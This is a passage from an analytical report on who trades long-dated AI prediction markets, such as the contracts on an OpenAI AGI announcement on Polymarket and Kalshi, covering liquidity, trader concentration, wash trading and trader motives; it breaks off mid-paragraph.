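# Who trades long-dated AI prediction markets, and whether they bias the prices

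## What are long-dated AI markets, and why do professional traders stay away?

A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay out if a particular event happens. People have traded such contracts on elections and sports for decades. In recent years they have also traded on questions about artificial intelligence, such as which company will have the best model at the end of the month, when a new model will come out, or whether a company will announce artificial general intelligence (AGI, a loosely defined term for AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can) before a certain date. Journalists and researchers often quote the prices as probabilities. Whether a price should be read that way depends in part on who trades, and this is a particular concern for AGI questions because they can take years to resolve and attract little money. In this report, a long-dated market is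 one whose question may take more than a year to resolve.

### Contracts and prices

A typical contract is a bet on a yes-or-no question. On Kalshi, an exchange regulated by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a Yes contract pays $1.00 if the event occurs and nothing otherwise, as *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) explains. A No contract pays the reverse. If Yes costs 12 cents, the buyer gains 88 cents if the event happens and loses 12 if it doesn't, and so breaks even on average when the probability is 12%. The price can therefore be read as a probability. Someone who puts the probability at 20% should buy Yes, and someone who puts it at 5% should buy No for 88 cents. Polymarket, the other large real-money exchange, runs on a blockchain and settles in a dollar-pegged digital coin, but the payoff is the same. One Yes and one No together always redeem for one coin, according to *The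 Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026), so the two prices have to sum to about a dollar.

Both exchanges run an order book. Buyers can leave a bid, which is a standing offer to pay up to some price, and sellers can leave an ask. The gap between the best bid and the best ask is the spread. A trade happens when somebody accepts a standing offer. The exchange can also match two buyers, such as one bidding 12 cents for Yes and one bidding 88 cents for No, and create a new pair of contracts, because their bids add up to a dollar. Some traders, known as market makers, keep both a bid and an ask in the book. They make their money from the spread and, according to Kalshi's guide to market making, generally have no opinion about where the price should go.

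An order book is only as good as the orders in it, and on an obscure question there may be none. The economist Robin Hanson proposed to replace the missing counterparty with a formula, an automated market maker that quotes a price at all times and adjusts it after every purchase. If traders have so far bought *y* Yes contracts and *n* No contracts, Hanson's rule sets the price of Yes at

e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

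where *b* is a number that the market's sponsor picks in advance. A larger *b* means that each purchase moves the price less. Take *b* = 100 and a starting price of 50 cents. A trader who buys 220 Yes contracts pays about $161 in total and pushes the price to 90 cents. If the event then happens, the trader collects $220 and the sponsor is out of pocket by about $59. However much people trade, the sponsor's loss cannot exceed *b* times the logarithm of the number of outcomes, which here comes to $69. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes *b* as a designed subsidy, and that seems the right way to think of it: the sponsor pays people to bring information to a market that nobody would otherwise make.

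Polymarket started with an automated market maker and moved to an order book as trading grew. With an automated market maker, someone has agreed to lose money so that a price exists. *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026) calls supplying liquidity to an order book a "profit-seeking activity", so a slow question may have no liquidity if supplying it isn't profitable.

Manifold, a third site, uses a play-money currency called mana that users cannot cash out. Users can trade with an automated market maker at any time or leave limit orders. On the Manifold question *Will OpenAI hint at ... or claim to have AGI by 2025 end?*, a single 750-mana purchase of No moved the price from 32% to 31%. Metaculus, which is often mentioned alongside these sites in discussions of AI timelines, is not a market. Its users submit probabilities, which the site combines and later scores for accuracy.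 Nobody takes the other side of a forecast, and a very confident user can't put more money behind a forecast than anyone else can.

A market's size can be measured by volume, the total amount traded over a period, or by open interest, the number or value of contracts still outstanding. For example, the log on Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, a page that displays Polymarket trades, shows one account buying 1,028 No contracts at 88 cents in May 2026 and another buying 1,028 Yes contracts at 12 cents at about the same time. The sizes match, so the two presumably traded with each other and paid a total of $1,028 for 1,028 new pairs of contracts, which raised open interest by that amount. If the Yes buyer later sells those contracts to a newcomer, volume will rise again but open interest will stay the same.

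### A company's announcement

The best-known AGI contracts are about OpenAI. Solflare's undated listing of Kalshi's market, *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, shows Yes at 15% for before 2027, 26% for before 2028 and 44% for before 2030. The market resolves to Yes if OpenAI announces by the deadline that it has attained AGI, and OpenAI is also the source for the outcome. Kalshi also has a market on whether any company will achieve AGI, which stood at 71% for before 2030 in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*. For that market, the company must state outright that it has achieved AGI, and phrases such as "near-AGI" or "AGI-like" do not count. Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2025) opened in October 2025 and runs to the end of 2026. It resolves mainly on official information from OpenAI, but a consensus of credible reporting can also be used.

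Strictly speaking, none of these contracts is on AGI itself. A laboratory could build a system that most researchers would call AGI but avoid the term for legal or political reasons. It could also use the term early to help sell a product. A trader who is right about the technology can lose in either case, so the bet requires research into what a company will choose to announce as well as into AI progress.

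Some people inside that company may know the answer before anyone else. Drew mentions in *When Will We Reach AGI* that companies are scrambling to stop their employees from betting on prediction markets with confidential information. A market maker that leaves offers in the book on an announcement contract will make a small profit on most trades, but may take one large loss when someone who has seen the draft announcement buys Yes.

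### Savers, gamblers and sharps

A professional trader here means a firm or person who trades for a living and needs a return that covers capital, research and time. The exchanges look big enough to support plenty of them. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) counts about $28 billion of volume on Polymarket and $24 billion on Kalshi between January 2024 and March 2026. *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (Whitaker and Mazlish, Works in Progress, 2024), which predates most of that volume, offers an explanation of why professionals would still pass over a question like AGI. It divides traders in any market into savers, gamblers and sharps.

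Savers buy shares and bonds to build wealth, because businesses use the money to produce something and pass on part of the gain. A prediction market produces no such gain. Traders can win only what other traders lose, minus fees, so pension funds stay away. Gamblers will accept a losing bet for the excitement, but they like a quick result. In late March 2024, Whitaker and Mazlish found £5,190 bet on the winner of that summer's Wimbledon, the biggest event in tennis, and £227,421 bet on a match then in progress at a minor tournament in Naples. Even for the 2020 US presidential election, 42% of the pre-election volume came in the last week.

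Sharps, who include the professionals, trade to profit from better analysis, so they need other people to profit from. Savers in the stock market and gamblers in sports betting provide huge pools of money that are there for other reasons. Sharps also prefer bigger markets because the same research earns more in them. A 1% edge on $1 billion is worth $10 million, while a 10% edge on $50 million is worth $5 million. Without savers and gamblers, a sharp can expect a small market full of other sharps.

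The theory behind this last worry is the no-trade theorem, which Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982. Suppose that traders start from the same prior beliefs and have already made every trade worth making for other reasons, such as insurance. Each then receives some private information. If all of them are rational, and everyone knows this, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on, nobody will trade on the new information. For example, suppose a trader does some research, concludes that the chance of an AGI announcement is 5%, and offers to sell Yes at 12 cents. A possible buyer had thought 12 cents a fair price, but knows that a rational seller would make this offer only after learning something that lowers the probability. The buyer therefore lowers their own estimate and declines. If the seller tries again at 10 cents, the buyer will reason in the same way.

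Nobody thinks real markets meet these conditions, and Whitaker and Mazlish call the theorem an unrealistic limit case. The assumption of common priors looks especially doubtful for AI. Two well-informed people can disagree about AGI because they start with different views of how technology develops, so neither has to take the other's offer as a sign of private information. This implies only that there will be some trading. A firm would trade against such people if they brought enough money to make it worthwhile.

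One objection to the wider argument is that options and foreign exchange are also zero-sum, yet professionals trade enormous amounts of both. Whitaker and Mazlish reply that many of those traders are hedging. They pay someone else to take on a risk they already carry, so both sides can come out ahead. Kalshi lists hedgers as one of its own three main groups of traders, along with market makers and people who think a price is wrong. An employee or a company might want insurance against the arrival of AGI, but it is harder to imagine one wanting to insure against an OpenAI announcement in an order book that holds a few thousand dollars.

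Prediction markets have become popular since 2024. In *Prediction markets need prestige*, Hanania says this refutes the essay's main thesis but supports some of its larger points. The AI contracts fit those larger points rather well, because gamblers bet mostly on AI questions that would be settled soon. By Drew's account, bets on OpenAI's latest model came to nearly $10 million in a single week, while Polymarket's contract on an AGI announcement drew less than $80,000 in its first seven months.

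### What a correct trader could earn

In June 2026, Struct recorded $9,139 of displayed liquidity in the AGI announcement contract, roughly the value of the orders waiting in the book, and a No price of 88 cents. A trader who was certain that no announcement would come and spent the whole $9,139 on No at that price would get about 10,385 contracts. If the trader is right, the contracts pay $10,385 at the end of the year, for a profit of a little over $1,200.

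Even this figure is too high. Orrery's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, a snapshot from the month before, gives nearly the same liquidity but notes that it covers the Yes and No books together, so only part of it was No for sale. A buyer who works through the book also pays more than 88 cents for the later contracts. Nor is anyone certain that there will be no announcement. A trader who puts the chance of one at 4% expects to make 8 cents per contract instead of 12, or about $830 in all. An analyst who costs a firm $200,000 a year costs around $800 per working day (my figure is illustrative, but most plausible salaries lead to the same conclusion), so one day of research would use up nearly all the expected profit.

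Buying No at 88 cents earns 12 cents if No wins, a 13.6% return in just over six months that would please most funds. But a firm would be put off by how little it could buy. A patient buyer could get more than the order book shows at any one moment, since new orders replace old ones, and one account put about $2,770 into No at 88 cents within a couple of days in May. Total volume since the contract opened, however, was only $78,000. Even a trader who had taken the No side of all of it at 88 cents would stand to make only about $10,000.

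With a multi-year contract the percentage return shrinks as well. Suppose Kalshi's "before 2030" contract trades at 44 cents with three and a half years to run, and a trader thinks the right price is 35. No costs 56 cents and is worth 65 on average. The expected gain is 16%, or about 4.3% a year, which is close to what short-term US government debt has recently paid with no risk of losing the stake. Nine percentage points is a large disagreement with a market, and here it earns almost nothing extra. (Both exchanges now pay interest on open positions, which improves the sum.)

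### Whether the wait alone distorts prices

If waiting is costly, it might also push prices in a particular direction. In a 2012 model by Antweiler, this happens because the two sides tie up different amounts of money. With Yes at 12 cents, a trader who thinks the price is two cents too low can expect a return of about 17% on the stake. A trader who thinks it is two cents too high has to put up 88 cents to buy No and can expect about 2%. As the wait gets longer, the second trader gives up well before the first. Unlikely events then end up overpriced and likely events underpriced, so both prices drift toward 50%.

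*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) tested this with simulated traders. Each market had ten traders, all copies of OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2. Each trader had $10,000 and instructions to be either moderately or highly tolerant of risk. The event had a true probability of 5% or 95%, which the traders did not know. Each trader privately saw the results of 200 random draws at that probability, and then all ten traded for ten rounds through an order book. Money left over went into a safe asset paying 4% a year or a risky one with an expected return of 10%. Maresca varied whether the event resolved in four days or two years and whether positions earned interest, and ran 100 markets for each of the four combinations.

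When positions earned no interest, the average gap between the final price and the true probability was 2.0 percentage points in the four-day markets and 2.8 in the two-year markets, a difference of 0.72 points before rounding. Maresca's extension of Antweiler's model had predicted about 6, and an earlier analysis by Page and Clemen of real trades on Intrade, a former prediction exchange, had found biases of 4.7 to 10.9 points in markets with more than 100 days to run. Participation fell more sharply. Agents ended the four-day markets with 75% of their wealth in contracts and the two-year markets with only 17%, and the spread roughly doubled. Paying interest on positions reversed most of the loss of accuracy and participation, but the final spread in the two-year markets was still about twice as wide as in the four-day ones.

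So the long wait removed most of the money from the market but hardly changed the price. If human traders behave the same way, lockup alone cannot explain a large error in the price of an AGI contract, and we have to look at who remains in the market and what they believe. I put some weight on this, but not much.

The agents received accurate information for free, so the traders who stayed were as well informed as those who left. In a real market, research costs money, and the people who leave first may be the ones who would have paid for it. No agent had a fixed view about AI or wanted to be seen taking a side. Maresca also removed the most cautious agents after pilot runs because they rarely traded. Maresca suggests that the larger biases on Intrade partly reflect real uncertainty about distant events. They could equally come from human traders with motives that the language models lacked.

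### Which contracts the trading firms quote

Professional firms do trade on the exchanges. Kalshi's own affiliate, Kalshi Trading, began trading on Kalshi's exchange in June 2021 and often accounted for a substantial portion of the quotes and volume, according to Kalshi's *Emergency rule filing* (2021). Susquehanna, a large trading firm, disclosed in April 2024 that it was making markets on Kalshi. Jump Trading had started doing the same by November 2025, according to Chmiel's *Prop Firm Jump Trading Enters Prediction Markets Under the Radar* (2025). A few months later, Jump arranged to take equity in both Kalshi and Polymarket in return for supplying liquidity. Blockhead's *Jump Trading stakes bets on prediction market boom with Kalshi Polymarket deals* (2026) likens this arrangement to a venture deal.

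Kalshi has published lists of the contracts its market makers cover, and none of them includes AI. The 2024 list in Kalshi's *What is the market maker program?* has stock indices, currencies and interest-rate decisions. A later list covers stock indices, cryptocurrencies and many sports events, including the Indianapolis 500, and market makers must post quotes for 98% of each hour during set periods. In June 2026, Kalshi's *Liquidity Provider Program* had one or two paid providers each for markets such as hourly weather in New York, oil, gasoline prices, music streams and the words Donald Trump would say. Nearly all the markets in that program resolve within hours, days or weeks.

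These lists don't prove that professional traders stay away. The 2024 page allows market makers to trade contracts that are not on it, and Kalshi's trade data carry no user identifiers, so outsiders cannot check who quotes the AGI questions. But firms' statements to reporters also suggest that they stay away. *Will Kalshi and Polymarket win over prop shops?* (Baird-Remba, 2026) found that most market makers were holding off because of patchy liquidity and legal uncertainty. *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket 'too thin' for institutional use* (Baird-Remba, 2026) reported that trades in contracts on financial events moved prices far too much. If interest rate markets are too thin for trading firms, AGI markets presumably are too.

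This could change. *The Firms That Power Prediction-Market Trades* (Horney, 2026) reports that the head of the exchange Novig, who has an interest in the matter, put the number of institutions not yet taking part at "two orders of magnitude more" than the number that are. *Institutional Access Increases in Prediction Markets* (Basar, 2026) reports that brokers including Cantor have also recently widened access to Kalshi's contracts. Easier access lowers the cost of trading any contract, but it does not increase the $1,200.

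Market-making firms on Polymarket are mostly anonymous, according to DeFi Rate's *Equity for Liquidity*, but the trades are public. In the May log for the AGI contract, a single account appears in 16 of 50 entries. It mostly buys Yes at 12 cents and sells at 13 to 15, which looks like market making on a very small scale. It bought about 2,956 Yes contracts in that log, and reselling them all for a cent more would earn it about $30. In June it was still selling at 13 cents, and its eight sales in the latest 25 entries would have brought in about $1.50 more than it had paid. The log doesn't show whether a person or a program ran the account, but it is very unlikely to have been a trading firm.

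Both exchanges also pay traders for leaving orders in the book. Kalshi's *Liquidity Incentive Program* offers between $1 and $1,000 per market per day, divided according to the size of each order and how close it is to the current price. Any market may qualify, and most ordinary US members can take part. On a contract where the spread brings in a few dollars a month, even the smallest reward could be worth more than the trading, and a hobbyist can collect it as easily as Susquehanna can.

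## How much money and how many traders are in these markets?

By 11 June 2026, 504 people had traded Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI before 2027. Struct counted 3,371 transactions and $78,000 of volume since the contract opened in October 2025. The volume averaged about $345 a day, or $155 per trader over the whole period.

The table compares this contract with two earlier versions of it and with Kalshi's AGI contracts. The Polymarket figures come from Struct, and the Kalshi volume from Solflare's *Big Tech & Business*, a listing of Kalshi markets. Both are third-party displays of exchange data. The open interest in the last row is a single unconfirmed reading.

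| Contract | Exchange | Deadline | Volume | Open interest | Traders | Date of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces AGI | Polymarket | 30 June 2025 | $273,000 | None (closed) | 422 | Mid-2026 |
| OpenAI announces AGI | Polymarket | 31 December 2025 | $358,000 | None (closed) | 1,000 | Mid-2026 |
| OpenAI announces AGI | Polymarket | 31 December 2026 | $78,000 | Unknown | 504 | 11 June 2026 |
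| OpenAI achieves AGI | Kalshi | Several, up to 2030 | $809,530 | Unknown | Not public | 8 June 2026 |
| Any company achieves AGI | Kalshi | Before 2030 | Unknown | About $1,500 | Not public | Mid-2026 |

These figures are about six months old as of December 2026. If the current Polymarket contract kept up its earlier pace, it would finish the year at roughly $150,000, less than half its predecessor's total.

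Struct lists exactly 1,000 traders for the contract that ended in December 2025. The other counts are not round, so 1,000 may be the most the site can display. If so, the true number is probably not much higher. The contract had 5,290 transactions, and its two sister contracts averaged 5.1 and 6.7 transactions per trader. At those rates, it would have had about 790 to 1,045 traders.

Some of the volume on the two finished contracts has little to do with anyone's view of AGI. Shortly before the June 2025 deadline, one account in Struct's log paid about $1,990 for 1,995 No contracts at 99.8 cents each, to earn about $4. This is close to lending money for a few days, but it adds as much to volume as a $1,990 bet on Yes at 12 cents would. Part of the gap in volume between the finished contracts and the current one may therefore close as its deadline nears.

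### How small is small?

Kalshi's OpenAI series has the largest total in the table, $810,000, although it covers several deadlines. The series is a tiny part of the exchange's business. Gouker (2026), in *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings*, put Kalshi's volume at about $142 billion for the third quarter of 2026, almost half of it in parlays, which are bets that combine several outcomes. At that rate, Kalshi handles $810,000 about every 45 seconds.

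Sports account for much of that trading, so the comparison makes the AGI contracts look more unusual than they are. The magazine Asterisk counted 2,821 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket that track risks such as wars and bank failures. The median market had $82,000 of volume, almost the same as Polymarket's AGI contract. The mean was about $1.3 million because a few of these markets attract most of the money. By this standard, the AGI contract's low volume is ordinary and doesn't need an explanation specific to AGI. Kalshi's contract on whether a major AI company will pause research for safety reasons before 2027 had $50,660 of volume.

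Open interest would be a better guide to how much people now have at stake, but few sources report it for AGI contracts. It can be well below volume, as it is in another new set of AI markets, which track the cost of renting AI chips. By late July 2026, Kalshi had recorded $4.4 million of notional volume in these markets, with about 517,000 contracts still open, and Polymarket had recorded $285,000, with about 130,000 open (Fortune, 2026). Notional volume counts each contract at the full dollar it could pay, so open contracts came to about 12% of volume on Kalshi and, if the two Polymarket figures use the same units, 46% on Polymarket. Applied to the $78,000 AGI contract, those ratios would give open interest of $9,000 to $36,000. This range is rough, since people may hold AGI contracts for longer than they hold chip-rental contracts.

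The two exchanges are also hard to compare because volume can mean either notional value or money paid. If the $809,530 for Kalshi is notional, buying one Yes contract for 15 cents adds $1 to it.

### Short-dated AI markets

The short-dated AI markets that gamblers prefer draw far more money. Kalshi's market on which company would have the best AI model at the end of 2025 had reached $8.1 million by late August, according to PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football* (2025). Kalshi had offered AI model contracts since 2023, and its AI volume had grown tenfold since January. In June 2026, with almost three weeks to go, Polymarket traders had traded $1.82 million on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of the month. A contract on whether OpenAI would release GPT-5.6 by 15 June had drawn $225,000.

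Two other Polymarket contracts were bets on which model would rank first on 13 June. Their combined volume was $111,000, more than the AGI contract's total since October.

Struct's *Openai Markets* lists $251 million and 244,000 traders for all Polymarket contracts tagged "OpenAI" as of 27 April 2026. The AGI contract's volume in June was about 0.03% of that sum. The tag is loose and even includes a contract on whether SpaceX will have the highest market value of the companies that go public in 2026, but the AGI contract's share would still be very small under a much stricter definition.

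Trading volume depends less on a market's formal deadline than on when people expect an answer. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* opened in August 2026 with a deadline at the end of 2027, so it counts as long-dated. But traders expected the IPO within weeks, and the market had $319,365 of volume by early November. That is about $4,100 a day, twelve times the pace of the AGI contract. Only $10,447 of the volume was on the outcome of no IPO by the deadline. Timing may not explain the whole difference, because an IPO is also a clearer event than an AGI announcement and investors have more reasons to care about it.

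The April list also gives recent activity for each contract, apparently over a day. Eleven accounts made 16 trades in the AGI contract, worth $2,630. In the contract on Anthropic's model, one of the most popular AI markets on the site, 59 accounts made 171 trades worth only $2,240. The AGI trades averaged $164 each in a market where most people bet a few dollars, which suggests that one or two accounts placed most of the money.

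### Three days of trading in May

This happened in the AGI contract the following month. The latest 50 trades in Struct's log covered about three days, came from 16 accounts, and totaled $3,697. All but six were below $50, and many were below $5. One account bought No twice for a combined $2,769, which gave it a dollar weight, meaning its share of the money that moves the price, of 75%.

Adding up the contract numbers shows that the 50 entries come from about 16 separate orders. There are more entries than orders because Struct lists both sides of each trade and one order can match with several others.

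Four accounts filled the largest order, which was for 2,107 No contracts at 88 cents. The small-scale market maker described in the previous section supplied 1,929 of the contracts, mostly by buying Yes and partly by selling 75 No contracts it already owned. Three other accounts supplied the remaining 178. The market maker then filled all of the large buyer's second order, for 1,028 contracts. Of the 4,139 contracts traded or created in the log, 2,957 (71%) passed between the market maker and the large buyer.

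The two were more evenly matched than they look in dollars. The market maker's entries add up to only $445, or 12% of the total, although it was on one side of 77% of the contracts. Yes cost 12 cents and No cost 88, so a No buyer looks about seven times as important as a Yes buyer with the same number of contracts. The imbalance becomes extreme near a deadline. At the end of the 2025 contract, one account sold 1,750 No contracts for about $1,750, while the account on the other side of the trade sold the same number of Yes contracts for $1.75. Dollar shares correctly describe how much a buyer could lose, but contract counts are a better measure of who supplied each side of a market.

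We can't tell from the trade log whether the large buyer is an AGI skeptic. The account's two purchases of No will earn about $366 if OpenAI doesn't announce AGI by the end of 2026. The buyer may think the idea of imminent AGI is silly, or may expect AGI soon but doubt that OpenAI's lawyers would let the company announce it. The buyer may also have no view on AI and simply want a 13% return in seven months. Or the purchases may have been meant to cancel Yes contracts the buyer already owned, or to offset a bet on another exchange.

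The Yes purchases are even more misleading, because the biggest buyer was the market maker, which was apparently buying to resell. A researcher who sorted these accounts into believers and skeptics by what they bought would have classed it as the strongest believer in AGI.

Four other accounts bought Yes contracts and then sold the same or nearly the same number within the three days, each at a small loss. The largest bought about 366 contracts for $48 and sold 365 of them for $42 within about a day. Together, the four accounts took part in trades covering 21% of the contracts in the log and ended up with almost no position. They may have changed their minds, tested a trading program, or wanted to increase their trading volume for reasons unrelated to AGI.

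Struct's log for June shows much less trading, with 25 entries worth $276 over about six days. One account again accounted for most of the dollars (58%), but it was a different account and it was selling No. The large buyer from May does not appear. In a market this thin, one person can make a few days of trading look heavily skeptical or mildly optimistic. Three-quarters is therefore a poor estimate of the biggest trader's share over the contract's whole life.

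### Concentration across Polymarket

Trading across Polymarket as a whole is heavily concentrated. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari, 2026) analyzed 1.14 billion trade records from November 2022 to August 2026. The recorded trades were worth about $41 billion and came from 3.1 million wallets, the blockchain addresses that people trade from. The top 1% of wallets accounted for 79.2% of all participation, and the top 1% of events for 64% of volume.

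Participation here means the total a wallet traded, with each trade counted once for the buyer and once for the seller. From the study's totals, the roughly 31,000 wallets in the top 1% traded an average of about $2.1 million each, and the other 99% averaged about $5,600. By this measure, a market maker that turns over the same $10,000 every day will rank far above someone who buys $100,000 of contracts and holds them for a year. Volume is an awkward measure of importance in long-dated markets, because a patient holder can have a lot at stake but trade very little.

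The platform-wide figure of 79.2% also doesn't show how concentrated trading is in a single AGI contract. One percent of the contract's 504 traders is five accounts, and nobody has published the top five's share of its volume. The platform-wide figure depends partly on wallets that trade huge sums on sports or elections and may never trade on AI questions. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues also found that only three of the 100 wallets that traded the most money were among the 100 that traded in the most events. The biggest traders seem to specialize, so an obscure contract may not attract any of them.

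Hosseinzadeh and colleagues also examined whether large and small bettors trade on different subjects. They took wallets that had bought Yes on only Kamala Harris or only Donald Trump in the presidential election market in September 2024. They separated out the top 5% of buyers, who had spent at least $2,788, and the bottom 5%, who had spent no more than $1.09. They then looked at what each group traded in October, excluding the election market. They compared groups on a scale from 0, meaning an identical spread of trading across subjects, to 1, meaning no overlap.

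Large Harris buyers and large Trump buyers had similar habits. They differed by 0.073 in the share of dollars in each subject, compared with 0.278 for small buyers on the two sides. In the share of wallets that traded each subject, the difference was 0.013 for large buyers and 0.061 for small buyers. The large buyers were also more alike than the small buyers on the study's four other measures.

If AGI markets work in the same way, large bettors on Yes and No may be the same sort of trader, while small bettors on the two sides have less in common. This would matter a lot for bias, but the evidence is thin. When the Harris and Trump labels were shuffled to test whether the gaps could arise by chance, four of the six results held up, but the two based on dollars did not. The large groups had only 303 active wallets in October, and people who spend a dollar on an election are an odd choice to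 represent small bettors in general. Traders who bet on the same subjects may also hold different beliefs, and the paper notes that buying a candidate's contract doesn't establish the buyer's politics or motive.

The large No buyer who accounted for three-quarters of the dollars in the AGI log would have fallen about $20 short of the cutoff for the top 5% of election buyers.

### Wash trades and spare wallets

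All the counts so far treat each trade as a real change of position and each wallet as a person, but neither assumption is safe on Polymarket. In a wash trade, someone raises volume by buying and selling without taking on any real position, for instance by trading between two of their own wallets.

*Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) estimated that nearly 25% of Polymarket's volume up to October 2025 was likely wash trading. Wash traders are hard to identify because honest market makers also buy and sell constantly and end up holding little. The method assumes that wash traders deal mainly with each other. It gives every wallet a starting score for how consistently it closes its positions, then recalculates each score as a weighted average of the wallet's starting score and the scores of the wallets it trades with, repeating this until the scores settle.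 Market makers that serve ordinary buyers end up with lower scores because those buyers often hold on to their contracts, while wallets that trade in a closed circle keep high scores. Trades between two high-scoring wallets count as likely wash trades.

The estimated share peaked at nearly 60% of weekly volume in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back to about 20% in early October. It was 45% in sports markets, 17% in election markets, 12% in politics and 3% in cryptocurrency. The study gives no separate figure for AI. It flagged 14% of the 1.26 million wallets that had ever traded, and some clusters contained tens of thousands of wallets.

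Traders most likely faked trades to earn a free token. Users expected Polymarket to launch its own cryptocurrency and give some of it to active traders, and Polymarket confirmed this plan in October 2025. Polymarket charged no trading fees at the time, and anyone could open more wallets without proving who they were. Its home page also ranked markets by their volume over the past day, so fake trades could draw attention to a contract. Fortune (2025) noted that the study does not suggest Polymarket itself was responsible.

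*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* reports a much lower wash share, with a median of 0.97% and a maximum of 22.2% across 600 markets. But its test catches only the simplest cases, in which a wallet trades with itself or two wallets swap sides in the same market within a few minutes. Polymarket has blocked wallets from trading with themselves since April 2023, and the second check would miss a group that passes contracts around among dozens of wallets. The paper presents its figure as a lower bound. The 25% figure is a better estimate of total wash trading, although Sirolly and colleagues stress that nobody can verify which trades were fake.

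It is hard to say how much of this affects the AGI contract. The four accounts that bought and quickly sold in May behaved as someone chasing a token reward might, but an impatient person trading $5 would do the same, and fifty entries are far too few to tell the difference. The method may also work poorly in a very small market, where a few regulars trading back and forth could look a lot like colluders. The motive for faking volume may have weakened a little now that there are fees. Struct shows none on the two 2025 contracts and $71 on the current one, about 9 cents per $100 traded.

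Wash trades distort volume more than prices, because they usually take place between the best bid and the best ask and the person making them isn't acting on a view about the outcome. The AGI contract's real volume would be about $76,000 if wash trades made up 3% of the total, the share found in cryptocurrency markets, and about $43,000 if they made up 45%, the share found in sports markets.

The 504 traders in the AGI contract are 504 wallets, and one person can use several, so the number of people is probably lower. If some people do trade from several wallets, the market will also look less concentrated than it is. Kalshi can count its customers more accurately because regulated exchanges have to check who they are, but it does not publish the number of people who trade its AGI contracts.

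## What motives bring people to a bet that may take years to pay?

The trade log of Polymarket's OpenAI contract records what each account bought, when, and at what price, but not why. The motive matters because it determines what the trader will do when the price changes. An investor who buys No for the return will stop once it costs more than they think it is worth, while someone who buys it to mock AGI may keep buying.

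A trader who cares only about money buys Yes when their probability for the event, *q*, is higher than the price, *p*. If each contract also brings a benefit *v* unrelated to the odds, the trader buys when *q* + *v* is higher than *p*. With Yes at 12 cents, someone who puts the probability at 5% will still buy if *v* is worth more than 7 cents. Motives differ mainly in where *v* comes from and in whether the trader gets it from holding Yes, from holding No, or from trading itself.

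### Eight motives and their traces

Hobbyists trade mainly for interest, practice or standing. Their stakes are small, but they still want to win, so they will take either side if the price looks wrong. Committed believers and skeptics hold firm public views on AI, bet on them sincerely and expect to profit. They would also switch sides at some price, but the market often never reaches it. A person who has publicly predicted that AGI will arrive by 2028 will buy Yes at 12 cents and at 40, and may never see a Yes price high enough to make No attractive. Insiders, who work for an AI company or know someone who does, also trade for profit, using facts that the public lacks.

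Expressive bettors buy a side to show an allegiance, hope or fear, and care little whether the price is good. Longshot buyers want a chance at a large prize for a small stake, and almost any event will do. Their demand may leave unlikely outcomes overpriced. Hedgers already stand to lose money if the event happens, so they buy Yes to offset some of the loss.

Promoters and reward collectors don't need an opinion about AI. A promoter trades to move a number that journalists will quote, perhaps to make a startup's pitch to investors look more plausible or to make a campaign against AI seem more urgent. Reward collectors trade, or leave orders in the book, because an exchange pays them to. In *p(doom)*, Knuppel interviewed the head of a four-person trading firm that could earn $200,000 a month in bonuses from prediction sites by hitting certain targets. That monthly sum is more than twice the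 total volume the OpenAI contract had drawn by June.

The table lists the pattern each motive should leave in trading data. These patterns follow from the motives' definitions, and nobody appears to have tested them on AGI contracts.

| Trader | Response to price | Side | Trades and holding time | Response to news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | Buys low, sells high | Both, over time | Many small trades, held for days or months | Trades soon afterward, in the direction of the news |
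| Committed believer or skeptic | Buys more as the favored side gets cheaper | One | A few larger purchases, held to the end | Often treats a setback as a chance to buy |
| Expressive bettor | Weak | One | One or two tiny purchases, then nothing | Buys when the topic is in the headlines |
| Longshot buyer | Wants a price of a few cents | Whichever is cheap | Small purchases across unrelated markets, held to the end | Little |
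| Hedger | Will pay somewhat too much | The side that pays when the hedger loses | Purchases sized to a possible loss, held to the end | Buys more as the threat grows |
| Promoter | Keeps buying as the price moves against the buyer | One | Bursts before someone quotes the price | Trades against unwelcome news |
| Reward collector | Follows the reward rules | Both, nearly balanced | Very many, held for minutes or hours | Cancels orders |
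| Insider | Accepts almost any price short of certainty | One | A large purchase from a new or quiet account, held briefly | Trades before the news |

Most of the trades in the May log were too small to classify by motive. A $3 purchase of Yes at 12 cents, held until the deadline, fits a hobbyist, an expressive bettor or a longshot buyer about equally well. The account's other bets would help distinguish them. A longshot buyer should also own cheap contracts on subjects such as hurricanes and third-party candidates, an expressive bettor should favor the same side of every AI question, and a hobbyist should sometimes sell. Polymarket's trades are public, so a researcher could check all 504 wallets for these patterns.

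The long wait should also change the mix of motives. A student who told Knuppel that betting was just fun was talking about a soccer match he was watching with friends. *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses* (Raab, 2025) profiles Foster McCoy, a day trader who bet $4,500 that Google's Gemini would be the best AI model of August 2025 and made $10,000 within hours. McCoy had traded $3.2 million on Kalshi since January, for a profit of $170,000. Traders can't turn over money that quickly in a contract whose price barely moves for months.

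Waiting years for a payout matters least to people who have only a few dollars at stake or who want something other than a profit. So expressive bettors, longshot buyers and committed believers probably make up a larger share of traders in long-dated markets than in short ones. This is an inference from incentives, and there are no counts to check it against.

### Paying to make a statement

The idea that people might knowingly accept a bad deal to make a statement comes from the study of voting. In *Democracy and Decision* (1993), the economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Loren Lomasky start from the fact that a single vote almost never decides an election. If a voter would be $10,000 better off under one candidate and has a one in ten million chance of casting the deciding vote, the expected gain from voting for that candidate is a tenth of a cent. Even slight satisfaction from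 supporting the other candidate will outweigh that. Brennan and Lomasky compare voters to spectators at a match, who cheer for their team without thinking that they will change the score.

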